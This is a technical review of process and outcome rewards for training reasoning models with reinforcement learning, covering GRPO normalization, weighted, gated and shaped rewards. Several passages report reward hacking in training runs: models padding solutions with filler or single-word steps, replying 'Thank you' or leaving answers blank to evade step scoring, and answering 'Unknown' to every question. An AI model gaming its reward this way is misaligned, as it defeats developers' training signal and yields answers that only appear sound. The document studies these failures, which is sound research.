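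The team had tried PRMs and given them up. They wrote that it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and hard to determine whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. They also thought that a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

They granted that PRMs are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but said that in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit was too small to justify the extra computation. Their account of the failed attempts includes no measurements, and they said it doesn't show that PRMs can't work. It is best read as one laboratory's judgment about whether PRMs were worth the extra computation, given the step labels then available.

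Outcome rewards are now standard for training models to reason. *VeriGate* describes the typical reward as depending only on whether the final answer is correct. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) reports a conventional sequence of imitation, reinforcement learning, and distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher model's predictions on text that the learning model wrote. The team put nearly all its effort into generating tasks with checkable results, and attributes essentially all of the improvement to better data and environments.

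Developers have also extended outcome feedback, which judges the finished product, to work that has no answer key. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes rule-based checkers for logic and code, and a model that checks answers in science and mathematics. For open-ended tasks, another model compares the response with a fixed reference. For research reports, a model marks each item on a list of criteria as satisfied, partly satisfied or unsatisfied.

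Researchers are returning to process feedback to train agents, which take many actions with tools before they produce a result. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that sparse rewards make long agent training runs stall or collapse, and describes several new methods for identifying which actions deserve credit. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a data-analysis agent trained only on outcomes stopped improving after about 200 training steps, as its attempts became too similar. With process rewards included, its attempts stayed more varied and its reward kept rising.

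### Step checking as a by-product

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, presents TIPS, a method designed to produce the effect that Uesato and colleagues had found by accident. TIPS trains a language model to judge finished solutions to problems. The model writes out its reasoning, labels each step of the solution right or wrong, and gives a verdict on the whole solution. Its reward is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. The step labels don't affect the reward, but GRPO gives every token the same advantage, so training reinforces the reasoning and the labels along with the verdict.

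The researchers tested the judge on ProcessBench, where it has to find the first wrong step in a math solution or report that there isn't one. A judge with only 4 billion parameters improved from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 after training on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels. GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 without special training, and OpenAI's older reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9. The improvement depended on written reasoning. In a test with a related model, the step-checking score rose by 13.9 points when the judge wrote out its reasoning and by only 0.7 when it gave labels alone.

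Two theorems offer an explanation. Together they put a lower limit on how much the judge's reasoning must reveal about which steps are correct:

information about the steps ≥ *U* − *E* − *S*

Here *U* is the uncertainty about the outcome before the judge starts reasoning, *E* is the uncertainty corresponding to the judge's error rate, and *S* is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if someone knew which steps were correct. All three are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

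Suppose *U* is 0.9 bits and *S* is 0.1. If the judge's verdicts are wrong 5% of the time, *E* is about 0.29, so the reasoning must contain at least 0.51 bits about the steps. If *S* were 0.7 instead, this lower limit would be below zero and the theorem would guarantee nothing. The theorem also guarantees nothing if the outcome is obvious at a glance or the judge is often wrong.

Even a limit well above zero doesn't guarantee accurate step labels. Reasoning that shows only that there is a mistake somewhere already contains some information about the steps, and that can be enough to satisfy the theorem. This seems to have happened with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose verdicts improved rapidly but whose score for finding the mistake peaked early and then fell.

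TIPS helped less with agents, raising average accuracy at finding an agent's first error by 2.5 to 5.4 points, depending on the model. The researchers point out that an agent may fail because it never took a necessary action, in which case there may be no clearly wrong step to find.

### Picking a solution and training on the score

Process reward models (PRMs) are usually better than outcome reward models at picking among finished solutions. Liu and colleagues collected results from five studies, and the PRM did better in every comparison. But they describe the need for PRMs in reinforcement learning as "under debate".

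A judge's mistakes do much less harm in selection than in training. In selection, the system that wrote the solutions has never learned from the judge's scores, so it could not have adapted to the judge's weaknesses. In training, the system is rewarded for anything the judge overrates, and each update makes the overrated behavior more common. Liu and colleagues describe systems that learned to pad their solutions with correct but unnecessary steps. If Solution C added three trivially true lines, its share of correct steps would rise from 2/3 to 5/6, but its final answer would still be wrong.

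DeepSeek's claim that process reward models (PRMs) inevitably lead to reward hacking now looks too strong. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a system trained on the scores of a PRM that reasons before judging averaged 41.1% on three sets of competition problems, against 38% for a system rewarded for correct answers. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a 4-point advantage over rewarding correct answers for a small math model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with no sign of reward hacking. That team scored each solution approximately by its worst step, so padding a solution with extra steps would not have raised its score.

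The 4-point difference between two rewards on the same Qwen model is evidence, but it would be more convincing on another family of models. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites a finding that Qwen2.5-Math models improve substantially even when rewards are random, whereas Llama and OLMo models don't. Training may be bringing out abilities the Qwen models already had.

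### How often the system succeeds unaided

With GRPO, outcome rewards provide no training signal when every attempt at a problem fails. If a system solves a problem 1% of the time and makes five attempts, the chance that any of them succeeds is only about 5%. If it solves the problem half the time, the chance of getting both successes and failures to compare is about 94%. Step scores can still separate better attempts from worse ones when all the answers are wrong.

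This may explain why process feedback did so well in Palandye, Glick and Kaul's *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026). They trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K and made five attempts per problem. The model solved 63.7% of the test problems with step scores alone, compared with 53.8% with outcome rewards alone.

DeepSeek had a similar experience with outcome training, which brought no meaningful gains on AIME problems for its early models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Those models fell into repetition as their answers grew longer. Outcome training did work on models with 32 billion or more parameters. But size can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek also trained a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in math, and it reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally trained version. What the model can already do before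 training probably matters more than its size. Settling this would require training a range of models on the same problems with the same step scores.

### Who or what labels the steps

Labels described as "process feedback" vary widely in quality. Palandye and colleagues compared each of the model's calculations with those in a reference solution. This method is exact and takes little work, but it needs a reference solution and may penalize a valid alternative route. The last calculation in a reference solution normally gives the answer, so their process-only reward probably also contained some outcome feedback.

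ProcessBench results show how much the source of the labels can matter. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on Math-Shepherd's automatic labels scored 28.9, while the same base model trained on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues scored 56.5. Some of that difference comes from the test itself, which checks whether a step is correct, whereas Math-Shepherd's labels measure whether the step can lead to the correct final answer.

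DeepSeek gave up on PRMs before judges as good as TIPS were available, so its complaint about automatic labels is now much weaker in mathematics. Its complaint about defining a step remains stronger, because reasoning models often try something, notice that it is wrong, and go back. A judge that penalizes every wrong line would discourage this, even when the failed attempt helped the model find the answer.

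Better step labels may also help less with selecting solutions than expected, because a judge can often identify a bad solution without locating the faulty step. When TIPS raised its judge's ProcessBench score by 25 points, the judge's accuracy at choosing among eight solutions rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%.

### Right answers and right reasoning

Lightman and colleagues graded solutions by their final answers, as do the math benchmarks on which R1-Zero did well. Uesato and colleagues would have found almost no difference between their two main approaches if they had graded only final answers.

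*Reward Granularity in RLVR* found valid reasoning in 22% of the solutions from its process-only system and 40% of those from its outcome-only system, on a sample of 45 questions (about 10 solutions against 18). These results seem to contradict the paper's abstract, which states that process feedback did at least as well on reasoning as on answers. The process-only system's solutions were also further from the reference length, despite a penalty for long solutions, and often contradicted themselves. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because the reward counted matching calculations, and a solution can contain many of those without forming a coherent argument. By contrast, the system that reasoned well in Uesato and colleagues' study had imitated complete solutions written by people.

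In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that outcome training favors shortcuts over real reasoning and that process feedback rules the shortcuts out. Both results follow almost directly from their assumptions. The first proof assumes that a shortcut already predicts the reward so well that real reasoning adds nothing, and that the shortcut is much easier to learn. The second assumes that shortcuts fail when somebody checks the steps. How often real training problems offer such shortcuts has to be tested empirically. Grade-school arithmetic probably offers few, since an ORM trained on its answers learned to check the steps.

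## Adding step scores and outcome scores with weights

The simplest way to reward both right answers and sound steps is to add the two scores together:

R = λ × step score + (1 − λ) × outcome score

The process weight, λ, runs from 0 (pure outcome feedback) to 1 (pure process feedback). In the pens-and-pads problem, Solution A is right throughout and scores 1 at every weight. Solution B reaches the right answer because its two errors cancel, and it scores 1 − 2λ/3. Solution C goes wrong only in the final subtraction and scores 2λ/3. When λ exceeds 3/4, C scores higher than B even though C's answer is wrong.

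| λ | A's reward | B's reward | C's reward | B's advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.71 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.07 | +0.63 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.71 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −1.07 |

As λ increases, training starts to discourage B well before C's reward overtakes B's. The three rewards average 2/3 for any λ, so B falls below the group's average once λ exceeds 1/2.

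A wrong solution outranks a right one when λ is greater than 1/(1 + *g*), where *g* is the wrong solution's lead in step score. That lead is 1/3 for C over B and can never be more than 1, so a λ of 1/2 or less guarantees that no wrong solution ranks above a right one. A small λ is less cautious under GRPO than it looks, even though the answer decides the ranking and the step scores only separate solutions with the same result.

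### When a small weight acts at full strength

Suppose the system tries a harder problem four times and gets it wrong every time, with step scores of 1/3, 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3. The outcome score is 0 for all four, so each reward is λ times the step score. If λ is 0.1, the rewards are 0.033 and 0.067, their mean is 0.05, and their standard deviation is 0.017. The advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. If λ is 0.9, the rewards are 0.3 and 0.6, the mean is 0.45, the standard deviation is 0.15, and the advantages are the same.

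Writing *s* for a solution's step score, *m* for the group's mean step score and *σ* for the standard deviation of the step scores:

advantage = (λ*s* − λ*m*) ÷ λ*σ* = (*s* − *m*) ÷ *σ*

The weight cancels unless λ = 0, in which case all the rewards are equal. Developers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation is approximate, but λ would have to be extremely small for this to matter. The weight also cancels when every answer is right, since the outcome score is again the same for the whole group.

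In a mixed group, the weight keeps the effect of step scores small, as the developer intended. When A, B and C are in one group and λ is 0.1, B's advantage is only 0.16 below A's, although their step scores differ by 2/3. In the all-wrong group, a step-score difference of 1/3 makes the advantages differ by 2.

So λ balances the two scores only when the system gets a problem right on some attempts and wrong on others. Otherwise, only the step scores affect training. How often this happens depends on the difficulty of the problems and the number of attempts in each group. If a system succeeds 20% of the time and makes five attempts per problem, all five will have the same outcome about a third of the time.

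Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, point out this effect in their own method. Each solution gets +1 for agreeing with the majority answer or −1 for disagreeing. Solutions that agree also get an adjustment of at most 0.05, based on patterns in the system's own confidence. But when all the solutions agree, λ approximately cancels and the adjustment alone determines the advantages.

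*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports this problem in a training run. The researchers wanted shorter answers and tried GRPO with a length penalty. When all the answers to a problem were correct, the division greatly magnified the penalty. Answers shrank very quickly at the expense of accuracy, and the researchers abandoned GRPO. The arithmetic is the same when a step score takes the place of the length penalty.

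The cancellation is sometimes useful. In a group containing only A and B, outcome feedback alone provides no training signal, while any positive λ gives A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1, which a developer who cares about sound reasoning would want. But the division magnifies errors equally. If a PRM scores two equally bad solutions 0.41 and 0.43, they also receive advantages of −1 and +1.

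### Making the weight count again

One fix is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. The four wrong solutions would then have advantages of ±λ/6, or about ±0.017 when λ is 0.1. The evidence that this helps is mixed. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports better results without the division when rewards are dense and noisy, as step scores from a PRM usually are, and little difference when rewards are sparse and noise-free. *GDPO* (2026), which also studies combined rewards, reports no improvement from dropping the division.

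*GDPO* instead normalizes each kind of reward separately and then adds the results. In the all-wrong group, the outcome part becomes zero and the step part becomes ±λ, so a small weight has a small effect again. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) also normalized answer checks and step scores separately when combining them under GRPO.

Normalizing the two scores separately, however, changes the meaning of λ in mixed groups. The step scores of A, B and C are less spread out than their outcome scores, so dividing each by its own standard deviation enlarges the step scores more. C now overtakes B when λ is about 0.63 instead of 0.75. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) rejects separate normalization for this reason and sets a floor under the standard deviation of the combined reward instead. The floor equals the standard deviation that right-or-wrong scores would have at a chosen success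 rate. For a rate of 90% it is 0.3, which would shrink the advantages in the four-solution example from ±1 to about ±0.06. The method applies the floor only where the system already succeeds nearly every time, to keep small differences in efficiency from producing large advantages. A developer who wanted the same protection in all-wrong groups would have to apply the floor there too.

Separate normalization makes more sense when the two rewards have very different scales. In *Two is better than one* (2026), one reward ran from 0 to 1, while the size of the other depended on the model's vocabulary. Adding them before normalizing gave the second roughly ten times as much influence on training as the first, and accuracy fell. If both scores already run from 0 to 1 and the developer has chosen λ deliberately, a floor is the better fix because it preserves that weighting.

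### Accuracy at different weights

Palandye and colleagues trained their half-billion-parameter model on each kind of feedback alone and on three weighted sums of the two. They kept λ fixed throughout each run, though a developer could also change it as the system improves.

| Process weight (λ) | Accuracy on 1,319 test problems |
|---|---|
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.75% |
| 0.1 | 49.30% |
| 0.5 | 57.40% |
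| 0.9 | 61.10% |
| 1 (process only) | 63.73% |

Accuracy rose as the process weight increased from 0.1, but a weight of 0.1 did worse than no process feedback. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflict. The cancellation explains how such a small weight could have a large effect, because with five attempts per problem, many groups would have had identical outcomes. It doesn't explain why the effect was harmful, since step scores also controlled those groups in the runs that did best.

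The dip could also be chance. The number of test problems alone leaves a margin of error of about 2.7 points on each accuracy, and the researchers trained only one model at each weight. The run at 0.1 trailed the others throughout training, so its low score wasn't only due to a bad final checkpoint, but a repeat with a different random seed might have scored differently.

A λ of 0.9 produced the second-best accuracy, even though it is well past the point where C outranks B. Such reversals were probably rare here, because a solution that matched most of the reference calculations would often also have the right answer.

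The mixture produced nearly three times as many solutions with valid reasoning as process feedback alone, but its accuracy was 2.6 points lower. At a λ of 0.9, which gives a tenth of the weight to the answer, 27 of the 45 sampled solutions (60%) had valid reasoning, compared with 10 (22%) for process feedback alone and 18 (40%) for outcome feedback alone. The mixture's solutions differed from the reference length by an average of 3.5 steps, compared with 6.5 for process feedback alone. The gap in valid reasoning between the mixture and process feedback alone is large even for a sample of 45, but it comes from only two training runs.

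The process-only system had the lowest share of steps matching the reference, 64%, although its reward was supposed to measure that share. The untrained model had 79%. The paper's reward formula divides correct steps by "total steps" without specifying whether those are the steps in the model's solution or in the reference. If the code divided by the number of steps in the reference, each extra line would have given the model another chance to match a calculation, with no loss of reward if it failed. That would explain both the long solutions and the low share.

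Results for larger models conflict. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) tried weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 on a PRM's scores while training a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, and performance rose with each increase. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit. It added progress scores after GRPO had normalized the outcome rewards, so their weight didn't cancel out.

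In experiments on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, step scores had 0.25, 0.5 or 1 times the weight of the outcome score (a λ of 0.2 to 0.5). Over 14 random seeds, accuracy stayed within 3 points of outcome-only training. At 5 times the weight (a λ of about 0.83), accuracy was 12.4 points lower. In a sweep of 43 runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, no setting beat outcome rewards either.

The heavy weight on step scores reduced accuracy from 25% to 12%, even though Singh and colleagues found that the training updates stayed closely aligned with an independent estimate of what would raise accuracy. Meanwhile, the model's choices became more random, and by a standard measure it moved about 30 times as far from its starting point as in the low-weight runs. The researchers think this fits with over-optimizing a reward that is useful in moderation.

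The sweeps tested different kinds of step score, so their results don't directly contradict each other. *ReasonFlux-PRM* used a trained judge, which can contribute information that the answer key lacks. Singh and colleagues used progress scores, which come from the same answer key as the outcome reward and so can help only with credit assignment. Their evidence for their kind of score is stronger because they repeated their runs over many seeds, but we can infer little from it about how well scores from a good judge would work.

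Progress scores also take a lot of compute. Finishing partial solutions four times from each of five points accounted for 91% of the text the model generated. When Singh and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of text, outcome-only training made 584 updates and training with step scores made 50, and the step-scored model finished 14.3 points behind. With equal training time, it was 7.8 points behind. It led, by 1.5 points, only when they compared the methods at the same number of updates and ignored the compute used. Compute matters much less for the reference matching that Palandye and colleagues used, which needs almost none once the reference solutions exist.

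### A task where step scores didn't help

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) introduces two sets of puzzles, one in logic and one in algebra, in which about half the questions lack the information needed for an answer. In the algebra set, the model must work out the price of a dish from a chain of comparisons, or reply "Unknown" if the chain is broken. Ordinary GRPO taught all three models tested to reply "Unknown" every time, which was right for about half the questions and required no reasoning.

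The researchers then tried many forms of process feedback, splitting the model's working into steps at sentences, line breaks or explicit tags. They scored the steps with another language model, with rules that checked intermediate values, and with measures of the model's uncertainty. They also tried a weighted combination of step and outcome rewards. None of these methods gave a useful signal on either set of puzzles with models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. They published no figures for these attempts, so readers can't tell which weights they tried or how close any attempt came to working. Their main complaint was that a plausible step score for algebra looked very different from one for logic.

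Adding a complete correct solution to each group of five attempts did work, since the group then always contained at least one success to compare with the failures. On the algebra puzzles, this raised the accuracy of the 1.7-billion-parameter model from 50% to 99.3%, though the other two models reached only 61% and 66%. A worked solution is also a form of process feedback, since it shows the model every step, but nobody has to turn the steps into scores or choose a λ. The method requires a correct solution to every training problem, which the researchers had because they generated the puzzles themselves.

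### Padding, and how to combine the steps

A weighted sum needs a single step score for each solution, and how a developer combines the scores of individual steps into that number affects how easily the system can game it. Suppose C adds lines that are true but useless, such as "£30 is more than £20".

| Step score | A | C | C with 3 extra lines | C with 27 extra lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 | 2 | 5 | 29 |
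| Average | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Lowest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a sum, two extra lines are enough to put C ahead of A, and more lines can raise its score without limit. With an average, C can get close to A but never reach it, though padding still lowers the λ at which C overtakes an unpadded B from 0.75 toward 0.6. Adding good lines doesn't change the lowest score, because the bad line is still there.

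In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems with a reward of 5 for a right answer plus a PRM's score, at most 1, for every step. The model learned to write huge numbers of tiny steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. A step consisting of the word "nothing" still scored 0.13, so about 40 of them earned as much as a right answer. One solution received a total of 146. Training with only the reward for right answers had raised the model's accuracy from 24.9% to 30.6%, but with the PRM's scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after the first pass through the data.

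The PRM's training labels probably contributed. Gao and colleagues labeled a step correct if any of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer. A useless step rarely ruins a solution, so it would usually count as correct.

Averaging did not fully solve the problem. When Gao and colleagues repeated the last sentence of correct solutions enough times, an averaged score favored the padded versions over the originals. A fixed penalty per step failed the same test. When they normalized the step scores as in *DeepSeekMath*, accuracy fell from 29.7% after two passes through the data to 12.4% after five.

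Two ways of limiting the total worked better. Clip subtracts a threshold from every step score and caps the result at zero, so a step can lower the total but never raise it. Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. When these differences are added up, everything cancels except the first step's score, so extra steps add nothing to the total. (This is close to reward shaping.) Using both methods removed the damage and raised accuracy to 31.4%, but that was only 0.9 points above training on right answers alone.

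A small λ gives less protection from padding than it seems to. When every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels λ, and the solution with the most effective padding gets the largest advantage. Training therefore rewards gaming the step scores most on the hardest problems, where developers most want help from those scores.

### Taking the lowest score

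Cheng and colleagues argue that the problem comes from summing the scores, which also gives each step credit for the steps after it. In one of their examples, a nine-step solution starts with three planning steps, followed by a calculation with mistakes. Their PRM gave the planning high scores and the mistakes low ones. Summing these scores made the planning more likely and the calculation less likely, so the system learned to plan without ever solving the problem.

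Their alternative gives every step up to and including the worst one the worst step's score, and gives later steps zero. Suppose a right step scores +1 and a wrong one −1. Under summing, C's three steps would receive +1, 0 and −1. Under the new rule all three receive −1, so the two correct steps are penalized as much as the bad subtraction. The method assigns credit less precisely, but it removes the gain from adding high-scoring filler.

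Using the lowest step score worked better than summing the scores in their experiments on a 7-billion-parameter math model. With summing, training collapsed after 25 updates. With the lowest score, it stayed stable for more than 200, and the model averaged 49.3% on five sets of math problems, compared with 48.3% for training on right answers alone. After 270 updates, the model began to exploit the reward in another way, by replying "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday" or leaving the answer blank. These replies contained no steps to mark as wrong, and the PRM scored each line without access to what came after it.

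An earlier version of the method had failed in a similar way. It compared each solution with the average score per step in the rest of the group, which penalized solutions for having more steps. The model learned to write its entire solution as one step, which left no separate steps to score.

Using the lowest step score as a solution's overall score has another disadvantage. If the scores are accurate, every solution with a mistake gets zero, so B and C look equally bad. The four wrong solutions to the harder problem would also tie, giving GRPO no training signal. A real PRM gives graded scores, which would break some of these ties, but taking the lowest one still discards most of the difference between a nearly correct attempt and a hopeless one.

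Cheng and colleagues got their best results by adding a few outcome scores. They supplied answers for about 800 of their 8,000 training problems and used step scores alone for the rest. The 7-billion-parameter math model then averaged 53.3%, and the researchers saw none of the blank or irrelevant replies. Nearly all of its 4-point gain over training with step scores alone came from one 40-question exam, on which it got 33 questions right instead of 24. On two other models, the mixture scored 2.0 and 2.7 points higher than the better of the two rewards used alone. These figures are for the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't reflect any later collapse in training.

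The answer check could also reward bad solutions. In a run with doubled step scores, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer. The checker marked them correct, the PRM had not learned to penalize repetition, and training collapsed within five updates.

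## Letting the result decide when step scores count

A weighted sum lets good steps make up for a wrong answer if their weight is high enough. Developers can rule this out with gating, which counts step scores only when the final result passes a check:

R = outcome score × (1 + μ × step score)

The constant μ sets the size of the bonus for good steps. If μ is 0.5, Solution A to the pens problem gets 1.5, B gets 1.17 and C gets 0. C gets nothing for its two correct steps because its answer is wrong, and padding it with true but useless lines doesn't raise its total. The three solutions rank in the same order for any positive μ.

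Under this rule, the three rewards give GRPO advantages of +0.95 for A, +0.43 for B and −1.38 for C. B contains errors that cancel, but training still makes it more likely, though less so than A. B's advantage turns negative only if μ exceeds 3. When every answer in a group is right, μ cancels out of the advantages, just as λ does in a weighted sum.

The drawback is that the system learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail, because every reward is then zero. *VeriGate* reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of its MATH training problems at the start, and on 39.9% after one pass through the data. On a harder set, the share fell only from 82.9% to 78.2%.

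### A gate for programming

*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied a gate to programming, in a method originally called Posterior-GRPO. The system writes out its reasoning and then a program. It earns 1 for following the required format and another 1 if the program passes every test. The system also earns a judge's score for the reasoning, between 0 and 1, but only if the program passes.

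Training the judge required no human labels. A larger model wrote reasoning for each problem, then an improved version and a deliberately damaged one, and the judge learned to score the better version higher. On pairs of sound and flawed reasoning that people had checked, it scored the sound one higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even so, the gated reward helped. A 7-billion-parameter coding model averaged 50.4% on a collection of programming tests before this training, 54.9% after training on outcomes alone, and 58.5% after training with the gated reward. On one of these tests, LiveCodeBench, all the improvement over outcome-only training came from easy and medium problems, and accuracy on hard ones stayed at 9.7%. A gate would produce this pattern if the model rarely solved hard problems in training, but other causes could too.

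Fan and colleagues also tried adding the judge's score whether or not the program worked. The score rose to nearly 1 within 50 training steps, but the programs stopped improving. Multiplying the judge's score by the share of tests passed worked better, but not as well as the strict gate. The strict gate wastes some information, since a program with a sound plan but a missing import can fail and get no credit for its reasoning.

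The same judge, trained only on programming, also helped in mathematics. Average accuracy on three sets of problems was 51.5% with the gate and 48.0% without it. Accuracy on the largest set, MATH-500, was 83.0% either way. Much of the difference came from the 2024 AIME, where the model solved 10 of the 30 problems with the gate and 8 without it.

### Comparing right answers with each other

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *PAPO* that a gate can also help very little. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on math problems while another language model graded the reasoning in each solution as 0 (fatally flawed), 0.5 (minor issues) or 1 (fully correct). Multiplying the grade by the outcome score gave 46.7% on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 competition problems, compared with 46.3% for outcome scores alone.

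When the model was trained on the grades alone, its accuracy reached 44.0% in the first 300 steps, but it then wrote longer and longer solutions, which got better grades. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps while the average grade approached the maximum.

Their own method, process-aware policy optimization or PAPO, computes two advantages and adds them. The outcome advantage compares all the solutions in a group as usual. The process advantage compares the grades of the right solutions with each other and is zero for wrong ones. If A, B and C form a group, using the step scores from the pens example:

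| Solution | Outcome advantage | Process advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.71 | +1 | +1.71 |
| B | +0.71 | −1 | −0.29 |
| C | −1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |

B now becomes less likely even though its answer is right, but C is still discouraged much more.

PAPO reached 51.3% on OlympiadBench. Outcome-only training peaked at step 750 and had fallen to 43.0% by step 1,090, while PAPO kept improving. Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to groups in which every answer is right. These groups become more common as the system improves, and they give outcome-only training no differences in score to learn from. By the end, 69% of solutions in outcome-only training had an advantage of zero, compared with 44% under PAPO.

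This explains PAPO's lead over outcome-only training, but it can't directly explain its lead over the plain product of grade and outcome. When every answer in a group is right, the product is just the grade, so the paper's formulas give both methods identical advantages. The 4.6-point difference must therefore come from groups with both right and wrong answers. There, the product gives a right answer with fatally flawed reasoning the same zero as a wrong answer, while PAPO distinguishes the two.

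Several checks suggest that the grades carried useful information. Training with random grades did worse than outcome-only training. Rewarding length among right answers briefly reached 47.0% and then fell to 40.5%. Among solutions with right answers, the judge agreed with the majority of three human graders 94.6% of the time. Across five model configurations and six tests, PAPO won 28 of 30 comparisons. However, the judge could see a reference solution, and the researchers had removed problems that a reference model never solved, so these runs make the main drawback of gating harder to see.

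Unlike a simple gate, PAPO can rank a right answer below a wrong one. Suppose eight of the 16 answers in a group are right, and seven of those get a grade of 1 while the eighth gets 0.5. The eighth has a total advantage of about −1.65, while each wrong answer has −1. Tan and colleagues used groups of eight, the largest size at which this can't happen.

### Step scores for hopeless problems

*VeriGate* reverses the gate, using a PRM's scores only if every answer in a group is wrong. If the group contains both right and wrong answers, only outcome scores count. If every answer is right, the system learns nothing from the group, because the researchers regard the problem as solved. As in the process version of GRPO, the method adds the scores of later steps to each step's own score, and it normalizes these totals across the group.

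The paper reports average relative accuracy gains on six tests of about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Low starting scores distort these averages. The larger model went from 6.67% to 10% on the AIME by solving three of 30 problems instead of two. That one extra problem counts as a 50% gain and accounts for about 8 of the 12 percentage points. In absolute terms, average accuracy was 3.0 points higher than with ordinary GRPO for the smaller model and 1.6 points higher for the larger. For the smaller model, the gain over Dr. GRPO, which used no step scores, was only 1.2 points.

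The evidence for the gate is stronger. Training the smaller model on the product of its step scores gave an average accuracy of about 10%. Using the same product only when every attempt failed gave 26.7%, compared with 27.8% for VeriGate. Most of the benefit therefore came from restricting when the step scores counted rather than from how the method spread them across the steps.

VeriGate can still reward bad behavior on the problems where it uses the PRM. The paper proves that a habit is not rewarded after normalization if it raises every step's total in a group by the same amount or multiplies them all by the same factor. But if only one solution in the group contains padding, the extra scores raise the totals of its earlier steps above those in the other solutions. In actual training, VeriGate reduced this kind of gaming but did not remove the underlying difficulty. When a different PRM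 scored its solutions and those of a system trained on the product of the step scores, VeriGate's averaged 0.14 and the other system's 0.03, but both systems got fewer than 2% of the answers right.

### Payments that cancel out

Potential-based shaping instead rewards the steps of every solution, but these rewards add up to the same total whatever the system does.

The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) use a bicycle example to show why this is needed. The rider loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move toward the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the rider gains a point each time it goes forward and back, and earns the most by never reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998, when their simulated rider learned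 to circle the starting point because they had rewarded progress toward the goal without penalizing moves away from it.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, solved the problem by giving each situation a score, called its potential and written Φ. The payment for a step is the change in potential:

payment = γ × Φ(situation after the step) − Φ(situation before it)

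The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With no discounting (γ = 1), the bicycle now loses 3 points for moving back, so it loses 2 points in total for going forward and back, as it did before the designer changed the rewards.

In the pens problem, suppose Φ is an estimate of the chance of reaching the right answer. It is 0.60 at the start, 0.80 after the pens are correctly priced at £12, and 0.05 after they are priced at £14. It is 0.95 after the pads are priced in either solution, and 0 once the solution is finished.

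| Solution | Pens | Pads | Change | Sum of payments | Outcome score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.20 | +0.15 | −0.95 | −0.60 | 1 | 0.40 |
| B | −0.55 | +0.90 | −0.95 | −0.60 | 1 | 0.40 |
| C | +0.20 | +0.15 | −0.95 | −0.60 | 0 | −0.60 |

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel and only the potentials at the start and end remain. The starting potential is the same for every solution to a problem, and the final potential is always zero. Shaping therefore lowers every solution's total reward by 0.60 and leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward can guarantee an unchanged best policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

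The potential has to be zero wherever an attempt can end, including where a length limit cuts it off. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One is worth 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the other is worth 100 and has a potential of 10. Without discounting, their shaped rewards are 1,000 and 110, so the learner prefers the worse ending.

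Ordinary step scores break this condition. A language model's situation includes every step it has written so far, so a developer could define Φ as the running total of the step scores, and the reward added at each step would then be that step's score. But with one point for each correct step, Φ would end at 3 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. Making Φ zero at the end would mean taking all those points back.

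The training algorithm also has to add up every later reward in full. If it counts only the immediate reward, as MONA does, the rewards cannot cancel. The process version of GRPO subtracts the group's average from every reward, which makes the total depend on the number of steps.

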